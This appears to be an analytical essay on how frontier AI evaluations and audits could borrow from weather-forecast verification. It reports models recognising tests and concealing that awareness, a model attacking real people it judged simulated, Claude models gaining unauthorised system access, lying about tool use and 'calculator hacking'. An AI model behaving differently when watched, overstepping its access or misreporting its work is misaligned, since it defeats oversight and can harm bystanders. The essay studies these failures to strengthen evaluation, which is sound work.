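Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train a model on a score and then judge it by the same score. But using a different score might be unfair to a developer who trained for the announced one. Gneiting and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller for probability forecasts, because every strictly proper score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

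Shared test data makes comparisons fairer, but it also encourages developers to tune their models to that data. Bröcker and colleagues see no clear way to prevent this tuning while keeping the comparisons fair.

They also point out that anyone who supplies forecasts, public or private, has an incentive to overrate them, and can do so without saying anything false by picking the variables, periods and scores that look best. Evaluators should therefore include tests on which AI models do badly. Nobody has a general method for finding such tests, and skilled people usually find faults such as rain over a desert by looking at maps.

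Good results in past cases are also weaker evidence for an AI model than for a physics-based one. If a physics-based model breaks a physical law built into it, somebody has made a mistake that others can look for. An AI model has only learned to produce forecasts that follow the law, and its forecasts may stop following it in an unusual storm.

It is also not settled who should do the testing. Bröcker and colleagues suggest independent reports like those that consumer groups publish. The American research centre NSF NCAR is developing something similar, a side-by-side evaluation called *BEACON* for insurers, governments and other users. Messori and colleagues write that independent evaluations of the newer probabilistic models are largely lacking, but they covered only peer-reviewed work, which left out the two October studies of records.

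### Why outsiders could test these models

Outsiders found most of these problems without help from the developers. They could do so because of conditions that evaluators of frontier AI mostly lack:

| | AI weather models | Frontier AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outsiders can download many models or use archived forecasts | The strongest models are closed |
| Training data | Mostly public, with known dates | Mostly undisclosed |
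| Outcomes | New observations every day | Developers hold most records of what happened in use |
| Baseline | Physics-based forecasts that meteorologists have refined for decades | Human baselines that are often weak or missing |

Access to weather models is incomplete too. Van Velthoven and colleagues had to choose models partly by whether they could get the forecasts or code, and they ask developers to publish full archives of ensemble forecasts. But a missing archive is a smaller obstacle for weather models, because anyone can start saving forecasts now and check them against each day's new weather.

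The dates of the training data may be the hardest part of weather model testing for AI evaluators to replace. A meteorologist who knows that a model's training data ends in 2021 can test it on the weather of 2022. An AI evaluator often can't tell whether a test question, or a close copy of it, was in a model's training data, and so has to keep questions secret or write new ones. The evaluator can still publish the scoring rule, because knowing the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right answer.

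Evaluators of frontier AI can get closest to the weather case by asking models to predict events that have not yet happened. No training data can contain the answers, and anyone can check the predictions later. This tests judgement about the world well, but it shows little about whether a model would help someone make a weapon or get around its own safeguards.

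## Independence, access and pay of AI evaluators

Bickel and Kim could check The Weather Channel's rain forecasts without its permission, but testing an unreleased AI model requires the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions.

### What developers let evaluators see

Most outside evaluators get no more access than ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 only a few had early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers could strongly influence when these tests took place, what they covered and what the evaluators published. Some developers' reports on new models mentioned outside testers without naming them.

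Evaluators often have little time. In 2025, Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that covertly pursue their own goals, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). That leaves little time to find a fault in a test, fix it and run the test again.

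How much access evaluators have can change what a test shows. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given Apollo and METR its models' reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, it let the model know that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still scored at least 99.6%, but in 52% of these samples the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the control samples. From the answers alone, Apollo would have seen the reassuring scores but not the signs of suspicion.

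Evaluators with good access may still not choose everything they test. The AI Security Institute's experts found a single attack method that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards across a set of malicious requests, but OpenAI had supplied the requests. Although this didn't protect OpenAI from a bad result, if the safeguards had held, readers would have learned only that they held for requests OpenAI had picked.

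### Pay and publication

Much less is public about how evaluators are funded. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations describes test conditions in detail but does not discuss who pays evaluators or who may edit their reports. Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, so it depends on developers for access but not for money.

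A rule that payment must not depend on the result is necessary but not sufficient. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable finding.

Some restrictions on publication do more harm than others. Despite Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's October 2026 assessment could still learn its conclusion and see that evidence was missing. A developer that can block a report entirely has much more power, because readers then don't know that anyone ran a test.

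AEF-1, a standard recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, covers disclosure of who the evaluator was, what limits the developer placed on access and publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. But it covers only the contents of reports, so it doesn't address reports that are never published. To address those, evaluators would have to preregister each test publicly.

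### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much confidence it can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
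| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents, records of decisions and computing power, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any process or decision that concerns them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
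| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and facilities at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but accept most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that they are testing the model customers use, and compare decision records with the written policy. AAL-3 auditors follow major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

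The higher levels mainly guard against abstraction errors, in which a finding is right about what the auditor examined but misleading about the company. For example, an auditor might approve a company's best-known product while a riskier model runs internally. The company might loosen a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request might still fulfil it in pieces across separate conversations. The public interface might be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

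Brundage and colleagues suggest checking different parts of a company at different intervals, because some change faster than others. Auditors could review safety culture and management once or twice a year, and look at new models and serious incidents as they occur. Software would have to monitor the settings that change from day to day.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 with large investments, but described AAL-4 as infeasible when they wrote. The cost estimates are equally uncertain, but a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of that revenue, so limited access and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably bigger obstacles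 than price.

A forecaster would notice that the levels describe how much evidence an auditor saw, but not how often the auditor is right. The two should be related, but nobody has measured whether they are. The sample conclusion for AAL-1, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", would remain true even if somebody used the system for such an attack the next day. Brundage and colleagues want watchdogs to measure whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. This would reveal careless auditing, but not mistakes that all the auditors make.

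### Access levels for the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act for models that pose systemic risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that developers who sign the code commit to giving independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, that access includes the model's internal components and versions without safeguards.

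The code does not define appropriate access in practical terms. It mentions three standards, "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators ask questions and read the outputs | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates and low-risk models |
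| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the test |

Deeper access makes some measurements much easier. An evaluator with black-box access has to ask a question many times to estimate how likely a model is to give a particular short answer, but one who can see the token probabilities can calculate this from a single run. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Evaluators with more time and information are also less likely to raise false alarms, so developers can benefit from giving access too.

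Charnock and colleagues treat the length of an evaluator's access separately from its depth. Evaluators currently get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The distinction is useful because three days of deep access might be worth less than a month of shallow access.

The levels are an interpretation of the code, and people could disagree about them. A developer could give evaluators the lowest of the three levels and accurately say that it had followed "best practice". A "significant jump" in capability calls for AL2 and a "step change" for AL3, but the difference between the two is a matter of opinion. Even people who use the same levels classify some kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues classify the ability to retrain a model on new data as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues classify it as grey-box.

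### The arrangement developers favour

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, set out their approach to third-party assessments in an August 2025 report, which describes three possible roles for outsiders. They can check the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or examining the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. They can test the model with their own methods. Or they can supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

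In all of this, outside work supplements the developer's own. Developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, based on what they expect to be most informative, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". The Forum has some good reasons for this. A developer's staff know the system best, few outsiders know about both AI and either weapons or hacking, and repeating every test would be slow and expensive.

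The main problem is that the developer decides how closely outsiders should examine its model. The Forum suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from the developer's danger thresholds, but an outsider would also want to check how far away the model is. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold shows how much judgments of that distance can differ.

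The Forum also defines outsiders broadly, allowing "sufficiently independent" employees of the developer to carry out some of the open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. They would also keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, and supplying missing expertise is roughly consulting.

OpenAI's 2026 proposals are more specific. OpenAI asks for fuller reports. It also advises evaluators on getting the best performance out of its models, and gives them reasoning traces where they need them to look for deception. This help improves evaluations, but OpenAI can withdraw it, and its playbook contains no promise of a minimum period of access or a right to publish.

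### Security as a reason to limit access

A frontier model is extremely valuable to thieves, and every person with access to it is another possible way in. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list seven risks from outside evaluation:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone who doesn't have it;
- tampering with it;
- discovery of ways around its safeguards;
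- accidental exposure of secrets;
- stolen login details;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Giving evaluators access to a model carries risks, some of which arise even when that access is fairly limited. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An honest evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes up the developer's staff time.

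The usual reply is that other industries handle similar risks. Companies considering a merger let selected people read both companies' secrets in "clean rooms", and many companies pay outsiders to try to break into their computers. An AI developer could let evaluators run tests on a model's internals without letting them copy the weights. It could give them accounts that expire automatically, record everything they do, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises. One employee could handle the evaluators' requests, and standard contracts would avoid the need to negotiate each arrangement from scratch.

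Newer software might go further by running evaluations inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip, so that neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

They conclude that developers can probably manage the risks and that leaks by evaluators are unlikely. This seems reasonable for AL1 and AL2, though the evidence comes mostly from other industries. The security argument against full access to the strongest models is much stronger, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back.

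But security concerns do little to justify some of the other restrictions. A second week of black-box testing hardly makes a model easier to steal, and neither does reporting that the developer's evidence was weak, as long as the report leaves out the technical details. Outside access can also improve security, since an auditor may find a badly protected server before a thief does. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies.

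Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that hide the questions from the developer, and they want developers to commit not to keep or train on them without consent.

### The audit law in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the bill's main advance on the laws in California and New York. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

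The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which came before the final text, contains these rules:

- The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings.
- The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.
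- The developer may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.
- The report must describe any material failures to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the methods and list conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy.

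This is a big improvement on access by invitation, because an auditor has a legal right to the evidence and a developer can't quietly withhold a report it dislikes. But the developer still makes the redactions, and it has to describe and justify them only as far as the need for secrecy allows.

The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the act, which mostly means writing a safety framework, following it and publishing the required reports. The developer sets its own danger thresholds in that framework, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass every year, much as a weather office could follow all its procedures and still issue poor warnings.

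The act's ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk comes closer to checking forecasts. Auditors should have to consider this ban, since it is in the section that the audit covers. But the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and it would be hard to prove that a company's description of a risk as "low" was unreasonable or made in bad faith.

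Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost, so the penalty alone gives a large company little reason to comply, and bad publicity would probably matter more.

The EU code is about letting outsiders test models, whereas an auditor under the Illinois act could probably do most of the work by reading documents and interviewing staff. The act also requires developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a developer could apparently answer that none did.

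### Who qualifies, and who checks the auditors

Under the engrossed bill, an auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) says in its subtitle that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is only a slight exaggeration, because METR and a few others have done similar work, but the generally accepted standards are for company accounts and nobody has agreed on detailed ones for frontier AI.

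The first audits may need both accounting firms, which know how to run an audit, and AI evaluators, which know how to test a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists work together under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole report. Under their proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Other specialists who own shares could still help if they disclosed them, because so many experts in the field have worked for AI companies and hold shares in them.

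Keeping auditors financially independent will be difficult in such a small industry. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and 11 to keep each below 10%. There may not be enough developers for that, especially if several firms compete for them. Brundage and colleagues suggested raising the limit or having auditors also work for other kinds of client. They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

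Financial auditors approved the accounts of the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard before both collapsed in fraud scandals. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could also certify auditors and withdraw their credentials.

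No such body existed by December 2026, but some states had taken steps towards one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a California law, enacted in September, that requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out audits covered by the law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, but the summary mentions no waiting period afterwards. Registration seems to require information and a fee, but no test of competence.

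A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system for "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up working groups to help identify safety standards. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license auditors, and its legislators may have a bill to consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

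Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's register has to open. The audit provisions in the Illinois bill do not assign anyone to license auditors or inspect their work, so during that year the main check on an auditor will be other people reading a redacted report.

### Three arrangements from the weather services

Weather services have been checked in three main ways:

| | Self-checking | Exchange among peers | Outside inspector |
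|---|---|---|---|
| Weather example | Local US offices verify their own storm warnings | Forecasting centres share standard scores through WMO | The Commerce Department's inspector general reviews the weather service |
| Funding | The forecaster's own budget | Each member's budget, plus staff at the lead centre | Money that the inspected body doesn't control |
| Legal standing | Internal rules are enough | An agreement on methods | A right to see records, question staff and report the findings |
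| Closest AI body | Developers' own safety teams | The international network of government AI institutes | An auditor under Illinois's law |

Self-checking is the cheapest and quickest arrangement, and the people who do it know where to look for errors, but they also know which results would embarrass them. The National Hurricane Center partly makes up for this weakness by publishing the errors of individual forecasts. An AI company could publish individual test results too, but outsiders could not observe its internal incidents as they can observe a hurricane.

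Peer exchange needs little legal power as long as the members want to take part. The network of AI institutes has public funding and has begun to agree on methods, but its members can't make a developer hand over a closed model. OpenAI and Anthropic tried another form of peer exchange in 2025, when they tested each other's systems. Both had the necessary skills and equipment, which few outside evaluators can match. But they are competitors, and each knew that if it published a harsh report, the other might do the same.

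An outside inspector needs the most legal support. The inspector general's staff could compare local offices' paperwork with the national database because they had access to both. They could also publish criticism without worrying that the weather service would hire someone else next time. The service could still reject some of their recommendations. The reviews also came years apart, which would be far too slow for AI models.

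No AI body yet combines these powers. The AI Security Institute has public money but no power to compel access. METR has published criticism of a developer's claims, but it relied on that developer for access to the evidence. An Illinois auditor will have a right to the evidence, but the company under audit will choose and pay the auditor. An inspector with all these powers can still apply the wrong test, as the 1866 inquiry arguably did when it judged FitzRoy's district warnings station by station.

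## Systems that recognise tests, and failures too rare to count

Even an evaluator with full access and secure funding would face two problems that weather services do not have. Measuring the atmosphere does not change how it behaves, but an AI system may behave differently in a test. Weather forecasters also build up a record quickly. Finley made 2,803 tornado forecasts in one spring, and 51 tornadoes occurred. The AI failures that people fear most are rare or have never happened.

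### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested, or may be. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts against people's intentions.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it. The figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the model raised the same possibility in 96% of real conversations, it would have no ability to tell tests from use, just as a forecaster who predicts a tornado every day catches every tornado but can't tell which days will have one.

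Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked whether each was a test. They calculated the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, which is 50% for a model that guesses. This chance ranged from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how well the models would recognise tests unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly.

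The gap can be much wider. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of tests as tests, and mistook only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Most of the tests were recognisable from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

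Models often recognise a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's frequent statements that it was being tested made the results unreliable.

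### What awareness does to behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 5% of real uses. The overall rates of misbehaviour are then:

- in tests, 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.3%
- in use, 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%

The test makes the model look four times safer than it is. But if the model misbehaved equally often in both states, the test would give the right answer however often the model suspected it was being tested. The AI Security Institute's 96% corresponds to the 0.96 in this calculation. It doesn't measure the 2% or the 10%, which determine whether the test is misleading. Such a high figure also makes the difference between those two rates harder to measure, because 1,000 test runs would include only about 40 in which the model did not consider that it might be in a test.

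*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. This is weak evidence that suspicion made the model more careful, since an obviously dangerous task might cause both. *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be correct, but guessed that it was expected to do the task and did it.

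Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed awareness and decreased when they added it. So awareness can make a model behave better in tests, but the size of the effect probably varies between models, and nobody has published it for Mythos 5.2.

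Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring the effect of awareness than the 96% does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge with information about the model's internal activity concluded that awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers can't correct the test results for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

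A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation.

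This makes bad results more informative than good ones. A model that attacks people because it wrongly thinks they are simulated could make the same mistake in real use. Good behaviour could come from improved training or from awareness of the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about which of these explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. More tests of the same kind would not settle this, since good results would fit both explanations.

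Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently in use. The 96% figure shows that Mythos 5.2 very often meets one of these conditions, but it is not evidence that the model behaves worse in use.

### No failures in 300 tests

Now suppose a model can't recognise tests. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 tests therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

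In general, the highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is about 3 ÷ n:

| Independent tests with no failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. An evaluator may have good reasons to expect a much lower rate, such as knowledge of how the safeguards work. But the 300 tests can't justify that expectation, so other people need to be able to check the reasons.

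### Why tests are seldom independent

The formula assumes that each test is drawn independently from the situations the model will meet in use, which is rarely true. An evaluator might write ten scenarios and make 30 versions of each. If all the versions of a scenario always gave the same result, the 300 tests would provide only as much information as ten, and ten tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Most real test sets fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

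Repeating the same question is also a poor substitute for asking new ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. The wording mattered even more. For one request, an innocent-looking rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%, so thousands of harmless answers to the original would have told evaluators almost nothing about the reworded version.

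Tests may share a fault too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cyber tests built by the same partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake, it did. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases but missed a batch that contained the fourth. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

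Dividing the four cases by 481 million would give a misleading failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The rate among tests with accidental internet access must have been far higher. The search does show that a developer may have to read hundreds of millions of transcripts before it can say that a serious failure happened only four times.

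Evaluation awareness also makes tests less independent. If a model recognises all 300 tests, the clean results describe only how it behaves when it recognises a test, and that condition may be uncommon in use.

### Why a new model weakens the old record

A developer may have a long, clean record for the model it is about to replace. How much of that record applies to the new model depends on how similar the two are. If the old model passed 3,000 independent tests and the new one has passed 300, the upper limit on the new model's failure rate is 0.09% if the two models have the same rate, and 1% if the old results are irrelevant. Neither model has failed a test, so we can't tell from the results which limit is closer to the truth.

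In OpenAI's records, rates of forbidden content can change a lot. Williams and colleagues report hateful content in 11 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies for GPT-5, 38 for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-5.2 and 39 for GPT-5.4. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. Rates also varied from week to week under the same model, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions and perhaps because people used it differently.

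Weather centres replace their models too, but they can run a new model on years of past weather and compare its forecasts with what happened. The nearest equivalent for AI is to run a new model on past conversations, although nobody knows how the users would have responded to its answers.

### Predicting results before seeing them

An evaluator could turn a test result into a forecast of how often a behaviour will appear after release, publish the forecast, and be scored on it once the outcomes are known. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan proposed a simpler version. A regulator would show a developer some test results for its model, describe further tests, and ask the developer to predict their results without running them. A developer whose predictions were little better than chance would show that it did not understand its model well enough to generalise from tests.

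Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. He also warns that a regulator who punished underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate the danger. His proposal only covers predictions about further tests, though, and a developer could predict those well while being wrong about ordinary use.

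### Forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimate the probability that each test request draws a harmful answer, even if it produces none in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of requests.

They found that the exponent of the highest failure probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more steps take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have a failure probability of 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 requests would probably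 have found no failures.

Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk needs attention, but a forecast of 10 failures would count as a success even if there were 100. The 90,000 requests also came from the same source as the 900, not from real use, so the study tested whether forecasts hold at a larger scale but not whether they hold between tests and real use. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of a useful answer.

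### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues checked forecasts against real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the share of replies showing each kind became the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, the same grader examined about 700,000 real conversations.

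They scored each forecast p with

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

where K is the number of replies with the misbehaviour and N is the number examined. This is the logarithmic score averaged over all the replies. To avoid infinite penalties, they added half an occurrence to every count.

Some of the forecasts were very good and others were poor. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate |
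|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the system that replayed the conversations and the real product. They estimate that a perfect replay would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

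In the best-known result, which covers three releases, the method correctly predicted whether forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Those 13 cases were only the ones in which the rate turned out to change by a factor of at least 1.5, and choosing cases by their outcomes invites the forecaster's dilemma. Over all 27 cases, the new method got 20 directions right and the usual tests got 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose outcomes the team had not seen when it made the forecasts, each method got seven of nine directions right, though the new method predicted the rate more accurately in six of the nine.

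The new method did not beat persistence, the forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the new method would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been left out. Weather forecasters would recognise the difficulty of beating persistence when little changes, and nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

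The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the replay system. The team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, but a weather service would still not accept a forecast revised after the storm, even if the forecaster hadn't seen what happened. Neither the original nor the revised forecasts clearly beat persistence. The team also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made its own method look worse, which is a good reason to trust the report.

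Outsiders could make similar forecasts, though less accurate ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. The replayed conversations also gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested. On three measures of the model's awareness of being tested, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use, while the usual tests were often tens or hundreds of times higher.

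### Risks that scored forecasts can cover

This kind of forecasting suits misbehaviour that happens at least a few times in every 100,000 ordinary conversations, such as false claims about completed work. Evaluators can score the forecasts within weeks of a release, so they could build up a record over several models.

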